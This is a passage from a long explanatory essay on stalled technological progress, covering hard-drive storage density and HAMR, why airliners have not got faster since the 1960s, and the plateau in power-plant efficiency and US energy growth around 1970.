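| 2023 | 1,400 | 16 | 122 | 13 | 50 |
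| 2025 | 2,130 | 15 | – | 25 | 66–70 |

Storage density grew about 42 percent a year from 2005 to 2010, then about 6 percent a year until 2023. Between 2010 and 2023, the price per terabyte fell more than sixfold, although density only a little more than doubled. Much of the difference probably came from higher-capacity drives. The average drive held half a terabyte in 2010 and nearly seven in 2023, so the cost of one motor and one case was spread over far more data. Filling the case with helium instead of air also helped makers fit in more platters, but each platter adds cost and the case has room for only a limited number.

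*The medium term prospects for long term* (Rosenthal, 2016) put the old price decline at 30 to 40 percent a year over three decades. At that rate from 2010 onward, a terabyte would have cost between 5 and 50 cents in 2025, but it cost $15. Rosenthal overestimated how fast the gap would open, predicting that disk space in 2020 would cost at least 130 times what the old trend implied. On IBM's figures it cost about 30 times as much, even assuming the old decline was 40 percent a year.

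### Why smaller bits forget

Heat can flip a magnetic grain. An energy barrier separates the grain's two directions, and its height is K × V, where V is the grain's volume and K measures how firmly the material holds its direction. The average time before heat pushes a grain over the barrier is

t = t0 × e^(KV / kT)

where t0 is about a billionth of a second and kT is the same thermal energy that lets electrons leak through a transistor. If KV is 60 times kT, the grain keeps its direction for more than three billion years. A grain with half the volume has a ratio of 30, and it flips after about three hours. Physicists call this loss of memory in small magnets the superparamagnetic effect.

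Drive makers cannot keep the grains large while they shrink the bits, because the border between two bits follows the edges of the grains. A bit made of a few big grains has a ragged outline, and the sensor misreads it. At a density of 1,000 gigabits (one terabit) per square inch, a bit measures 51 by 13 nanometres, according to *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era*, a talk by a Seagate technologist (Trantham, 2026). A bit that size holds roughly a dozen grains about 8 nanometres across.

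The remaining option is a material with a higher K. If a grain's volume halves, K has to double to keep the data safe. But the magnetic field needed to flip the grain also rises roughly in proportion to K, and the field a write head can produce is limited because the best magnetic alloys, made of iron and cobalt, saturate at about 2.4 tesla. So engineers could make grains that were any two of small, stable and writable, but eventually not all three.

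Kryder's team at Seagate put off the problem by reviving perpendicular recording, an older method that stands the bits on end instead of laying them flat along the track. A soft magnetic layer under the film strengthens the head's field by drawing it straight through the grains. In 2005 Kryder expected 400 to 500 gigabits per square inch within four years, and the best drives of 2009 reached 530. He expected a terabit per square inch around 2011, but drives didn't reach it until 2014. The first drive to do so also overlapped its tracks like roof shingles, which makes rewriting data slower.

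### Limits that moved

Earlier predictions of a limit had proved too low. Frey and Sun point out that the projected maximum density rose exponentially over the years. Seagate's chief executive, Dave Mosley, recalled in Semafor's *Seagate CEO sees 'no limit' to storage technology as streaming, AI beckon* (2026) that people once put a number on the superparamagnetic limit and "we blew right through it." The formula was right, but forecasters assumed a particular film, head and number of grains per bit, and engineers changed all three.

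Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School studied an earlier case in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992). In the 1970s, drive makers used heads machined from ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, and expected to replace them with thin-film heads, which are made much like chips. Engineers at different companies disagreed about how far ferrite could go. IBM switched in 1979, while Hitachi and Fujitsu kept refining ferrite and reached storage densities well beyond the point where IBM had abandoned it. Christensen concluded that an S-curve often flattened at a particular company because its engineers expected the technology to reach its limit and stopped improving it. Companies that switched early to new components gained no strategic advantage over those that waited.

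His explanation fits the slowdown after 2010 less well. If one company's pessimism had caused it, a rival should have kept increasing storage density. But the highest density in any maker's drives rose only from 1,000 gigabits per square inch in 2015 to 1,400 in 2023, so unheated recording was probably close to a physical limit.

### The long wait for HAMR

Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) gets around the three-way conflict by heating the film only during writing. The film's grains have a very high K, so they are stable at normal temperatures even when they are tiny. A laser heats a spot just ahead of the write head by several hundred degrees, which makes the magnetization of the grains there easy to flip for about a nanosecond. The spot then cools, and the grains hold the bit.

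Seagate was already working on heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) when Kryder described it in 2005. In 2016 the trade press reported that HAMR drives would ship the next year. They reached customers in quantity only in early 2025, 23 years after Seagate first demonstrated the technique (Rosenthal, *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead*, 2025). By spring 2026 Seagate had begun shipping 40-terabyte drives (Rosenthal, *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026*, 2026), which hold about 4 terabytes per platter.

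The new method raised density from 1,400 to 2,130 gigabits per square inch between 2023 and 2025, or 23 percent a year. Two years are too few to call a trend, and new technologies often improve fastest at the start. Trantham also notes that as grains shrink further, they no longer all lose their magnetism at the same temperature, which blurs the edges of a heated bit, and that smaller sensors pick up more thermal noise.

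### Floods, mergers and flash

Rosenthal points out that the slowdown began in 2010, before the late-2011 floods in Thailand that people often blame for it. The floods swamped drive factories and temporarily made the slowdown worse. The average price of a drive rose from $54 in 2011 to $65 in 2012, and the price per terabyte did not fall in 2012. In 2013, as production recovered, the price per terabyte dropped 29 percent.

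Mergers are another possible cause. About a dozen companies made hard drives in the mid-1990s, and only three were left by 2015: Western Digital, Seagate and Toshiba. But the last big mergers closed in late 2011 and 2012, so they also came too late to start the slowdown. Igami and Uetake estimated that the incentive to innovate rises steeply as the number of companies goes from one to three, then levels off or becomes mixed, which would make three makers roughly enough to sustain innovation. In *Mergers and Innovation*, Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2018) found that after the industry went from five makers to three, research spending, patenting and product measures all improved at Seagate, while the results for Western Digital were mixed.

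The physical difficulty of improving drives may have partly caused the mergers. An executive at the drive maker HGST told Igami and Uetake that as improvement got harder, "the industry has to pool people and talents".

Flash memory did more lasting damage to the hard-drive market. It stores bits as electric charge on a chip, with no moving parts, so it finds data much faster than a disk. Flash cost 18 times as much per terabyte as disk space in 2010 and still about eight times as much in 2015. But a hard drive has a minimum price, because even the smallest one needs a motor, a platter, a head and a case. In 2015 the average drive sold for about $60, while the chips for 128 gigabytes of flash, enough for a modest laptop, cost about $51. Anyone who needed only that much storage could get the faster product for about the same money. In 2005 Kryder had expected disks to replace flash cards and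 spread into phones and cameras, until the average American owned 10 to 20 of them. Tom's Hardware's *High capacity HDD roadmap* now calls laptop drives "almost extinct".

The remaining market was bulk storage, where buyers wanted the cheapest terabyte and would pay extra for little else. According to Rosenthal, Seagate once studied the market for very long-lived disks and found that nobody would pay the small additional cost.

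Revenue shrank as a result. From 2008 to 2010 the price per terabyte fell 2.7-fold and customers bought 2.6 times as much capacity, so revenue stayed about the same. From 2012 to 2020 the price fell 5.3-fold, but customers bought only 3.1 times as much, and revenue dropped by 40 percent. In *The Impact of Areal Density and Millions of Square Inches* (2013), IBM researchers Decad, Fontana and Hetzler expected slower density growth and makers' reluctance to invest to end the historical price declines. The market research firm TrendFocus later described drive makers cutting development budgets and staff and backing fewer, safer projects, in contrast to chipmakers, who can spread the cost of research over processors, memory and communications.

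Rosenthal thought this could reinforce itself. If makers sell fewer drives, they have to spread their fixed costs over fewer units, which helps flash compete, and lower profits leave them less to spend on the next technology. In 2016 he called it the possible start of a "slow death spiral" and feared that makers would know how to build HAMR drives but be unable to sell them profitably.

### Applying the three tests

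No law of nature limited hard drives to the density they had in the 2010s. IBM's comparison of prototypes with products shows that the density of drives on sale in early 2025 had already been demonstrated in the laboratory in 2012. But a laboratory prototype does not have to last for years as a cheap drive does, and conventional recording on its own had nearly reached its limit.

The cost of moving to HAMR is harder to judge, because drive makers have not published what each generation cost to develop. HAMR needed a new film, a new head and a tiny laser that lasts for years next to a spinning disk, and Rosenthal wrote in 2016 that the industry had consistently underestimated its difficulty and cost. This suggests that costs jumped suddenly, as they tend to when a technology approaches a physical limit. HAMR's two decades in development are weaker evidence, because perpendicular recording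 was also an old idea by the time drives used it.

Laptop owners no longer wanted more disk capacity, almost regardless of price, while data center operators wanted a lot of it, but only if it was cheap.

Both physical and economic limits contributed, and the order of events suggests that the physical ones came first. When density growth slowed in 2010, drive sales were at their all-time peak of 652 million and revenue was still $33 billion, so a shortage of money cannot have started the slowdown. It more likely prolonged the slowdown by delaying a difficult and expensive replacement technology, which would have arrived sooner if sales had been growing.

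### Prices in 2026

HAMR avoided the outcome Rosenthal feared, mainly because of data centers, which buy most of the drives sold today and need even more storage because of AI. The industry's revenue roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025. *AI infrastructure fuels rising cloud storage demand across data centres* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 about 90 percent of Seagate's capacity was going to business customers, some of whom were already trying to secure drives for 2029.

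For everyone else, disk space has become more expensive. External drives more than doubled in price in under a year (Brosdahl 2026, *External Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled in Under a Year*). Flash storage has also doubled in price, amid a wider shortage of memory chips (Shanklin 2026, *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*). If hard-drive makers' average price has doubled too, a terabyte of disk space costs about $30, roughly what it cost in 2018.

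Supply is lagging demand because drive makers lack the factories to make more of their existing drives. They had added little capacity in a decade, and by September 2025 customers were waiting more than a year for large drives. The shortage could last a while, because after the lean years suppliers have reason to be wary of building for a boom. During a smaller spike in 2016, one analyst thought they were "far better off" with tight supply than with idle factories.

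More money may speed up development, but Seagate does not promise a return to the old pace. It plans to go from 40-terabyte drives in 2026 to drives of 80 terabytes or more by about 2033. Doubling in seven years is growth of about 10 percent a year, close to the average since 2010.

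## Why do airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s?

Airliners have not become faster in more than sixty years. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at 525 knots, or about 600 miles per hour (mph). Airliners today cruise at 480 to 510 knots, or 550 to 590 mph, according to the aeronautics professor Mark Drela in MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* The Douglas DC-3, the standard airliner of the late 1930s, flew at about 200 mph, so speeds had tripled in the 22 years before the 707, doubling roughly every 14 years. If speeds had kept rising at that rate, airliners would now fly at about 18,000 mph, slightly faster than a satellite in low orbit.

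### The air speed record

The air speed record is the highest speed that a crewed aircraft has officially reached. Most of the figures below are official records for aircraft that take off under their own power.

| Year | Aircraft | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Wright Flyer (the brothers' own estimate) | 31 |
| 1913 | Deperdussin | 127 |
| 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | 267 |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 seaplane | 441 |
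| 1945 | Gloster Meteor, a jet | 606 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | 1,132 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | 2,070 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | 2,193 |

The airspeed record doubled about every 13 years from 1913 to 1965. It has risen only 6 percent since then, and the SR-71 has held it for fifty years. The rocket-powered X-15 flew twice as fast, reaching 4,519 mph in October 1967, but a bomber had to carry it into the air and its fuel lasted only a few minutes.

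Air forces paid for most of the post-war records. They lost interest in ever faster aircraft once missiles could shoot down a high, fast bomber and satellites could do much of the spying. Fuel was already a worry in the 1950s. *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier*, in Invention & Technology, reports that the US Air Force at first expected its planned supersonic bomber to fly most of the way below the speed of sound and speed up only near the target.

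### Forecasts that extended the curve

In 1953 members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the highest speeds people had reached, from walking and riding to trains and aircraft, to persuade their colleagues that spaceflight was near. They predicted from the curve that something would reach orbital speed in late 1957, and Sputnik did so that October.

The rocket engineer Stine (1961), in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, extended the same curve. Because it bent upward even on a logarithmic scale, he concluded that people would travel at "near-infinite speeds by 1982". Stine noticed that the speed of every kind of vehicle levels off at its own practical limit, but he assumed that a faster kind would always follow. Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, objected that the curve joined four or five unrelated histories. Overlapping S-curves did keep electronics improving for decades,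 but each new electronic technology served much the same customers as the last. Rockets instead served armies and space agencies, and airlines had no use for them.

*New Directions for Forecasting Air Travel Passenger Demand* (Garvett and Taneja, 1974) describes two more careful methods tried by Ralph Lenz, who worked on forecasting for the Air Force. One used military aircraft to predict airliners, which had lagged behind them in speed by six years in the 1920s and by eleven in the 1950s. Military aircraft passed 1,400 mph in 1958, so an eleven-year lag pointed to a Mach 2 airliner (one flying at twice the speed of sound) in 1969. Concorde made its first flight that year, although it did not carry paying passengers until 1976. But the same rule implied a Mach 3 airliner by 1976, and nobody has built one. Garvett and Taneja warned that the method is only as good as the logical connection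 between the two trends. Air forces would pay for short bursts of speed, while airlines needed to carry passengers cheaply for hours.

Lenz's other method was a logistic curve with orbital speed, 17,400 mph, as its ceiling:

speed = 17,400 / (1 + 140 × e^(−0.652x))

where x is the number of decades since 1920. The formula gives 446 mph for 1940 and 1,540 mph for 1960, both within 5 percent of the records at those dates (469 and 1,526). For 2000 it gives about 9,900 mph, which is 4.5 times the actual record. The ceiling was a genuine physical limit, since an aircraft going faster would leave for space, but the record stopped at an eighth of it.

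Official expectations were slow to adjust. Business Jet Traveler (2018) recalls a NASA outlook that set 1995 as the target date for a second supersonic airliner, much larger than Concorde. The later *Aircraft Historical and Future Developments*, from the UN's climate panel (IPCC), projects that average airliner speeds will not rise significantly above 500 knots over the following 50 years.

### Drag, heat and range

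An aircraft sends pressure waves ahead of it at the speed of sound (Mach 1), which is about 660 mph in the cold air at cruising height. As the aircraft approaches that speed, the air flowing over its wings passes Mach 1 before the aircraft does, so shock waves form and drag rises steeply. Embry-Riddle's aeronautics textbook describes a related problem that fighter pilots met in steep dives during the Second World War, when the nose pitched down and sometimes could not be raised again. Swept-back wings delay the rise in drag, which let the 707 cruise close to Mach 1.

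Heat becomes a problem at higher speeds. Air that piles up against the nose of an aircraft warms to about

T × (1 + 0.2 × M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin and M is the Mach number. At cruising height the air is at about 217 K, or −56 °C. The formula gives −25 °C at Mach 0.85, 117 °C at Mach 2 and 334 °C at Mach 3. Concorde's designers chose Mach 2 because ordinary aluminium alloys can survive it, while Mach 3 would have required titanium or something like it. When the A-12, a spy plane closely related to the SR-71, first cruised at Mach 3.1, its wiring fell apart and it lost nearly all its hydraulic fluid.

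An engineer can work out how far an aircraft flies on a given load of fuel with the Breguet range equation:

R = (V / c) × (L / D) × ln(W1 / W2)

Here R is the distance, V is the speed, and c is the weight of fuel the engines burn each hour for every pound of thrust. L/D, the lift-to-drag ratio, is how many pounds of aircraft one pound of thrust can keep in the air. W1 and W2 are the aircraft's weight at the start and end of the cruise, so the logarithm depends on how much of the weight is fuel. The comparison below uses round figures for Concorde and an early Boeing 747, the large subsonic jet that competed with it.

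| | Boeing 747 | Concorde |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise speed V (mph) | 560 | 1,350 |
| Fuel per hour per pound of thrust c (lb) | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio L/D | 17 | 7 |
| (V / c) × (L / D), in miles | 15,900 | 7,900 |
| Fuel for a 3,500-mile cruise, as share of starting weight | 20% | 36% |

Concorde's engines burned twice as much fuel per hour as the 747's for the same thrust, but the aircraft flew 2.4 times as far in that hour, so it used slightly less fuel per mile for each pound of thrust. However, Concorde needed about 2.4 times as much thrust to hold up each ton because its lift-to-drag ratio was lower. Supersonic flight wastes energy in shock waves and requires a thin shape that produces little lift at low speed.

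Concorde also needed fuel for take-off, climb and reserves, so fuel made up about half its take-off weight. Passengers and cargo made up only 6 percent, compared with 20 percent on a 747. Using an extra 1 percent of take-off weight for fuel would therefore have cut this load by a sixth. With 2 percent less range, Concorde could not have crossed the Atlantic.

Science ABC says Concorde burned about 47 pounds of fuel per mile with 100 seats, or 0.47 pounds per seat-mile. Wide-body jets around 1980 used about 2,450 British thermal units per seat-mile, or 0.13 pounds of fuel. Concorde therefore burned about 3.5 times as much fuel per seat-mile as those jets, and probably five to seven times as much as the newest airliners.

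On a 3,500-mile crossing, Concorde burned about 1,200 pounds more fuel per seat than a wide-body. At an illustrative price of $2.50 a gallon, that is around $440. The flight was about 3.7 hours shorter, so each hour saved cost roughly $120 in extra fuel, before the cost of the aircraft itself. Plenty of business travellers would pay that, but most holidaymakers would not.

Slower flight saves money in other ways too. Drela says fuel economy is the main reason airliners have slowed down slightly since the 707, and that flying faster increases fuel use especially sharply with modern engines, which have a large fan at the front. These engines push a lot of air backwards gently, which takes less energy than pushing a little air hard, but the fan casing adds drag that grows with speed. A slower aircraft can also have less sharply swept wings, which makes it smaller, lighter and cheaper.

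### Concorde in service

Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962. Their treaty had no exit clause, which kept Britain in the project after it had come to regret it. By 1973 spending had reached about five times the first estimate of £150 to £170 million. Both governments wanted prestige and a stronger aircraft industry, and neither necessarily expected a profit. In effect, they funded a development that airlines would not have paid for.

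Concorde's manufacturer had projected sales of up to 250 aircraft, and at one point airlines held options on more than 100. By the time Concorde entered service in 1976, an oil shock had made fuel more expensive and the 747 had made crossing the Atlantic cheaper. Concorde cost twice as much as a 747 to buy and to operate, and had a quarter of the seats. Nearly every airline cancelled its options. Only 14 aircraft entered service, all with the state airlines of Britain and France, which got them at a steep discount.

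Building so few aircraft made each one more expensive. Development spending of roughly £800 million came to £57 million per aircraft over 14 aircraft, but would have come to £4 million each over 200. By Wright's law, at a learning rate of 20 percent, the 200th aircraft would also have cost less than half as much to build as the 14th. But a longer production run would not have reduced the fuel each aircraft burned.

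British Airways planned to fly each Concorde 7.5 hours a day but averaged 2.6, about one Atlantic crossing. At first only the London to New York route made money. The airline later reported profits after dropping the other routes and raising fares, but its accounts left out the cost of developing and buying the aircraft. An Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, and the fleet returned to service in late 2001, when air travel was slumping. AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?* attributes Concorde's retirement in 2003 to that slump and to the predicted cost of maintaining a 1960s design that the manufacturer declined to keep supporting.

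### The Boeing 2707

The American competitor never flew. President Kennedy announced a supersonic airliner programme in 1963. Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast* describes how Boeing showed journalists a mock-up of its planned 1,800-mph aircraft, the Boeing 2707, three years later. Its wings were to swing outward for take-off and back for supersonic flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What About a Mach 3 Transport* had listed the drawbacks of such wings in 1961 as extra weight and mechanical complexity. The design became too heavy to cross the Atlantic, and each fix added more weight, so Boeing switched to a fixed wing in 1968.

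In late 1969 the government told Boeing to make the 2707 quieter around airports, which required a heavier engine and wing. Boeing then expected the aircraft to weigh 100,000 pounds more than a 747 and cost twice as much, while carrying two-thirds as many passengers. It told the government that it no longer planned to put the 2707 into production. Boeing had paid for all of the 747's development itself, but it had objected to paying for even a quarter of the 2707's.

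Congress stopped funding the 2707 in 1971, after the programme had spent more than $800 million, just as it later stopped funding the Superconducting Super Collider. Arena Magazine's *The Dream of Speed* gives the opposing votes as 216 in the House and 51 in the Senate. The National Research Council's *Aeronautical Technologies for the Twenty-First Century* (1992) attributes the decision to concerns about economic viability, the environment and immature technology.

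### The ban on supersonic flight over land

The shock waves from a supersonic aircraft merge on their way down and reach the ground as a sonic boom along the whole flight path. In 1964 the government tested repeated booms over Oklahoma City, and 27 percent of residents said they could not learn to live with them. A bomber that crossed the United States averaging about Mach 1.5 broke windows and drew more than 10,000 complaints.

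In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) imposed a policy limit on speed by banning civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States without special permission. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the rule limited speed instead of noise because researchers could not yet say how much sonic boom people would accept.

The US government is now trying to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it, a few months after XB-1, a small test aircraft from the American company Boom Supersonic, broke the sound barrier over California. Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026) reported that a bill to do the same had cleared the House by early June 2026. The FAA published a proposed rule that summer and has until June 2027 to finish it. The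 rule would allow supersonic flight over land if the boom adds no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot to the pressure at the ground. Concorde's boom added around 2 pounds per square foot, about 18 times the limit.

One way to comply is to fly only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels at about 760 mph in the warm air near the ground but 660 mph at cruising height, so the shock waves bend upward as they descend. In still air, they never reach the ground if the aircraft flies below about 760 mph, or Mach 1.15 at cruising height. That speed is about a third faster than today's airliners fly, and would save about an hour on the 2,450-mile flight from Los Angeles to New York.

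NASA is testing another approach with the X-59, a research aircraft whose long, thin shape keeps the shock waves from merging into a loud boom. It first flew faster than sound, at Mach 1.1, in June 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *NASA X-59 Makes First Supersonic Flight*). Within days it had reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, and Ryan (2026), in *NASA X-59 Hits Planned Supersonic Test Conditions*, says that flights over communities come next. Boom Supersonic hopes to sell an airliner that would fly at Mach 1.7 over water, with a target of 2030 for commercial flights (Karp, 2025). None of the three big jet engine makers would build an engine for it, so Boom is developing its own.

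### Was it the ban or the running costs?

People who blame regulation say that the ban on supersonic flight over land destroyed the market before a better aircraft could arrive. Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* argues that the ban made supersonic airliners a bad investment, so manufacturers worked on efficiency instead. Boom has an obvious interest in this argument, but the arithmetic supports part of it, because losing every route over land shrank the possible market and raised the cost of each aircraft. Air & Space Magazine's *Why We Don’t Have an SST* blames politics and entrenched business interests, and considers a supersonic airliner "within the state of the art".

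There is stronger evidence that operating cost mattered more than the ban on supersonic flight over land. Airliners stopped getting faster in 1958, and Boeing gave up on producing the 2707 before the ban existed, although by then many people expected one. Concorde lost money on most of its routes over water, where the ban did not apply. Boom itself concedes that Concorde had "unworkable airline economics". The Soviet Union's Tu-144 flew supersonic over land between Moscow and Alma-Ata with government approval, and the state airline dropped it because it was too expensive to run. However, the Tu-144 was a poor design that burned even more fuel than Concorde, so its failure is weak evidence about how a good design would have done.

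Airlines have turned down extra speed that the ban on supersonic flight over land would have allowed. In 2001 Boeing offered them the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown just below Mach 1. The airlines preferred lower fuel bills, and Boeing dropped it the next year in favour of what became the 787.

Subsonic aircraft also kept getting cheaper to run, so any supersonic design had to compete with falling costs. *Variables Affecting a Supersonic Transport Market*, an analysis by a research office of the US Congress, therefore compared a new supersonic airliner with a future subsonic one instead of the jets already flying. By one widely used estimate, fuel burned per seat has fallen by 70 percent since the early jets, although Transport & Environment (2005) questioned how well that figure represents the whole fleet. In the 1990s NASA and several manufacturers worked on a 300-seat, Mach 2.4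 aircraft, which they thought could find a large enough market on ocean routes alone. They stopped in 1999 because the design could not meet the noise limits they expected at airports and struggled to match the cost per seat of ordinary jets.

The three tests point to a mixed ending. Concorde carried passengers at more than twice today's speeds for 27 years, so no law of nature stopped airliners at 600 mph. But the next step was unusually expensive. Jets had cost airlines about five times as much as the propeller aircraft they replaced, but they carried more people at nearly twice the speed. Concorde cost twice as much as a 747 and had a quarter of the seats. Even at 2.4 times the speed, and if it had flown as many hours a day, it cost 3.3 times as much for the same carrying capacity. Much of that increase came from the physics of supersonic drag. Some passengers were willing to pay for the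 speed, but too few to fill a large fleet. Most of the others would probably have flown supersonic at an ordinary fare, so demand for speed was probably not saturated.

The ban then shrank a market that was already small. Without it, several dozen supersonic airliners might now be flying business travellers between cities, and Concorde might have had a better successor, but most passengers would probably still be flying at about 560 mph. The new American rule will test this only partly, because an aircraft that has to stay near Mach 1.15 over land loses most of the extra speed its passengers would be paying for.

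## Why did power-plant efficiency and American energy growth stall around 1970?

Power stations improved for longer than aircraft did before stalling. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station, which opened in New York in 1882, turned about 2.5 percent of the energy in its coal into electricity. By 1960 the average American steam plant converted 32 percent, and steam plants have hardly improved since. The price of electricity, adjusted for inflation, stopped falling around 1970, and after 1973 American energy use grew at about a quarter of its earlier rate.

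A steam plant burns fuel to turn water into high-pressure steam, which spins a turbine that drives a generator. A condenser then cools the steam back into water. Engineers measure how much fuel the plant burns, in British thermal units (Btu), for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. A kilowatt-hour is 3,412 Btu, so a plant that burns 34,120 Btu per kilowatt-hour is 10 percent efficient. The first row below is for Pearl Street, and the others are American averages.

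| Year | Fuel per kilowatt-hour (Btu) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1882 | 138,000 | 2.5% |
| 1902 | 92,500 | 3.7% |
| 1932 | 20,700 | 16% |
| 1950 | just under 15,000 | 23% |
| 1960 | 10,800 | 32% |
| 1970 | 10,500 | 32% |

Power-plant efficiency doubled about every 14 years between 1902 and 1932, but the next near-doubling took 28 years. After that, new plants became less efficient. *Forward into the Past* (Gordon 1992) analysed almost all the American plants that burned coal, oil or gas between 1948 and 1987. Coal plants that opened in the mid-1960s needed about 9,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour in their first full year, and those that opened in the mid-1980s needed 10,600.

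### The Carnot limit and hotter steam

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that every engine driven by heat has a maximum efficiency, which depends on only two temperatures:

efficiency = 1 − Tc / Th

Here Th is the temperature at which the engine takes in heat and Tc is the temperature at which it gives off waste heat, both in kelvin. A typical steam plant of the 1960s heated its steam to about 538 °C (811 K) and condensed it at about 38 °C (311 K). The limit for those temperatures is 1 − 311/811, or 62 percent.

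A real steam plant cannot reach 62 percent because its efficiency depends on the average temperature at which heat enters the water. Most of the heat enters while the water is still warming up and boiling, well below the peak temperature. Gordon puts the theoretical limit for steam plants at about 48 percent, which corresponds to an average of roughly 325 °C. Boilers also lose heat up the chimney, turbines lose energy to friction, and the plant's pumps and fans use electricity. The typical plant therefore reached only about 33 percent, and the best reached 40.

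Engineers could raise efficiency by making the steam hotter, but the gain was small. Raising the peak steam temperature by 100 degrees Fahrenheit (56 °C) lifts the Carnot limit from 62 to 64 percent, which saves at most 4 percent of the fuel. According to Gordon, a rise of that size between the 1950s and the 1960s made corrosion fifty times as fast. One plant manager spoke of "new diseases like stress corrosion cracking". Resisting corrosion took expensive steel alloys, and plants had to shut down for repairs. Engineers designed the Eddystone plant near Philadelphia, which opened around 1960, for steam at 649 °C, but its operators later ran it at about 610 °C.

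### Bigger plants that broke down more

Once efficiency levelled off in the late 1950s, manufacturers put more effort into building larger units (a unit is one boiler with its turbine and generator). By engineers' rule of thumb, a 1 percent increase in capacity adds only 0.6 percent to the cost of the equipment, because a vessel's volume grows faster than its surface. Doubling a unit's capacity therefore multiplies its cost by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, and cuts the cost per megawatt by 24 percent. In 1948, 58 percent of new American units were smaller than 50 megawatts, and by 1987, 60 percent were larger than 500 megawatts.

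Large units turned out to be unreliable. Gordon reports that units above 600 megawatts were out of service up to five times as much as those of around 100. In the 1970s, 100-megawatt units were available 83 percent of the time and 900-megawatt units only 63 percent. By the rule of thumb, the larger unit costs 58 percent less per megawatt, but the extra downtime reduces that advantage to 45 percent. Large units were still cheaper on equipment cost alone, but utilities also had to pay for repairs and replacement power.

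Some of the trouble came from physics. A large turbine spins so fast that a 7-pound blade can be under 33 tons of force. Much of the rest came from manufacturers' haste. Before the Second World War, they had waited to see how one generation of equipment performed before designing the next, but they stopped waiting when demand rose fast after the war. Supercritical boilers, in which the pressure is so high that water turns to steam without boiling, made up 63 percent of new installations in the early 1970s. Their unexpected maintenance problems then drove the share down to 6 percent by 1981–82.

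Gordon took much of this history from Richard Hirsh, a historian of technology whose 1989 book on the industry is the standard account. *Fifteen Years Later* (Hirsh 2013) calls the result "technological stasis" and blames the habits of executives, engineers and manufacturers as much as the hardware. Later evidence supports him on reliability. For equipment from Westinghouse, a leading manufacturer, the rate of forced shutdowns after the first year of service fell from 9 percent for units shipped in the late 1960s to 0.5 percent for those from the early 1980s. Efficiency did not recover in the same way.

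Gordon did not think utilities had run out of demand for bigger units. The average new plant of the late 1940s had two units side by side, and its owners would presumably have bought one large unit instead if a cheaper one had been available. Environmental rules came too late to start the trouble, which appeared in equipment from the early 1960s, before the main clean-air law of 1970. They made it worse afterwards, because scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, use power and need extra staff.

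### Electricity prices and the 7 percent forecast

Electricity had been getting cheaper since the industry began. By Gordon's figures, its real price fell about 7 percent a year from 1899 to 1948. His index shows a post-war fall of only about 1 percent a year up to 1973. But *Average Retail Prices of Electricity, 1960-2011*, a table from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), shows a fall of nearly 4 percent a year in the 1960s. In 2005 dollars, a kilowatt-hour cost 9.7 cents in 1960 and 6.9 cents in 1969. The price stayed at about 7 cents until 1973, then climbed to 11 cents by 1982. It later fell, but did not return to the 1969 level in any year up to 2011.

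Electricity prices were flat from 1969 to 1973, which fits Hirsh's argument that the technology stalled before the oil crisis. Their rise after 1973 needs another explanation. Coal prices rose almost 16 percent a year in the 1970s, more than quadrupling over the decade and about doubling after inflation. Raising a plant's efficiency from 33 percent to the theoretical limit of 48 percent would have cut its fuel use by only 31 percent, so even a perfect steam plant could not have kept electricity from getting more expensive.

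Utilities had meanwhile planned for demand to grow about 7 percent a year, which would double it every decade. This was cautious for the time, since generation had grown 8.5 percent a year in the 1950s and almost 7.5 percent a year in the 1960s. But part of that growth came from connecting new customers. Only 8 percent of American homes had electricity in 1907. By 1950 even farms were mostly connected, at about 80 percent, so this source of growth was running out well before prices rose.

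Large plants took many years to build, so utilities had to order them long before they knew whether anyone would need them. When bills rose, customers cut back, and electricity use fell in 1974 and again in 1982. Hirsh puts growth from 1973 to 2012 at about 2 percent a year. That rate slightly more than doubled demand over the 39 years, whereas 7 percent growth would have multiplied it by 14.

In the 1970s demand grew just over 4 percent a year and capacity 6 percent, so by 1980 the industry had about a fifth more capacity for each kilowatt-hour it sold than in 1970. Utilities became less attractive to investors as their return on equity fell from 6.5 percentage points above their bond yields in 1966 to 3.8 points below in 1980. State regulators, who had routinely approved new plants, began asking utilities to help customers save power instead.

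Growth in total energy use, which includes fuel for cars, heating and factories, also slowed. Total use grew about 3.4 percent a year from 1950 to 1973 and 0.9 percent a year from then until 2007, and has been roughly flat since. Energy use per person rose from the equivalent of a steady 7.7 kilowatts in 1950 to about 12 in the 1970s and has since fallen below 10. Oil accounts for a good part of the fall, as its use peaked at more than 5.8 kilowatts per person in the 1970s (Suits, Matteson and Moyer, 2020) and was 30 percent lower in 2019. Electricity use per person kept rising for another three decades. Total power generation then levelled off around 2010 (BNN Bloomberg, 2022), though data centers have since helped to push it up again.

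### Nuclear forecasts and reactor costs

Many people expected nuclear power to take over from the stalled steam plants. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who had run the government's Oak Ridge laboratory, called the 1950s and 1960s "periods of energy euphoria". He thought the euphoria peaked with a 1962 report to the president by the Atomic Energy Commission, which then promoted and regulated nuclear power. The table compares the commission's forecasts of American nuclear capacity with what utilities built.

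| Forecast made | For the year | Forecast (gigawatts) | Built (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
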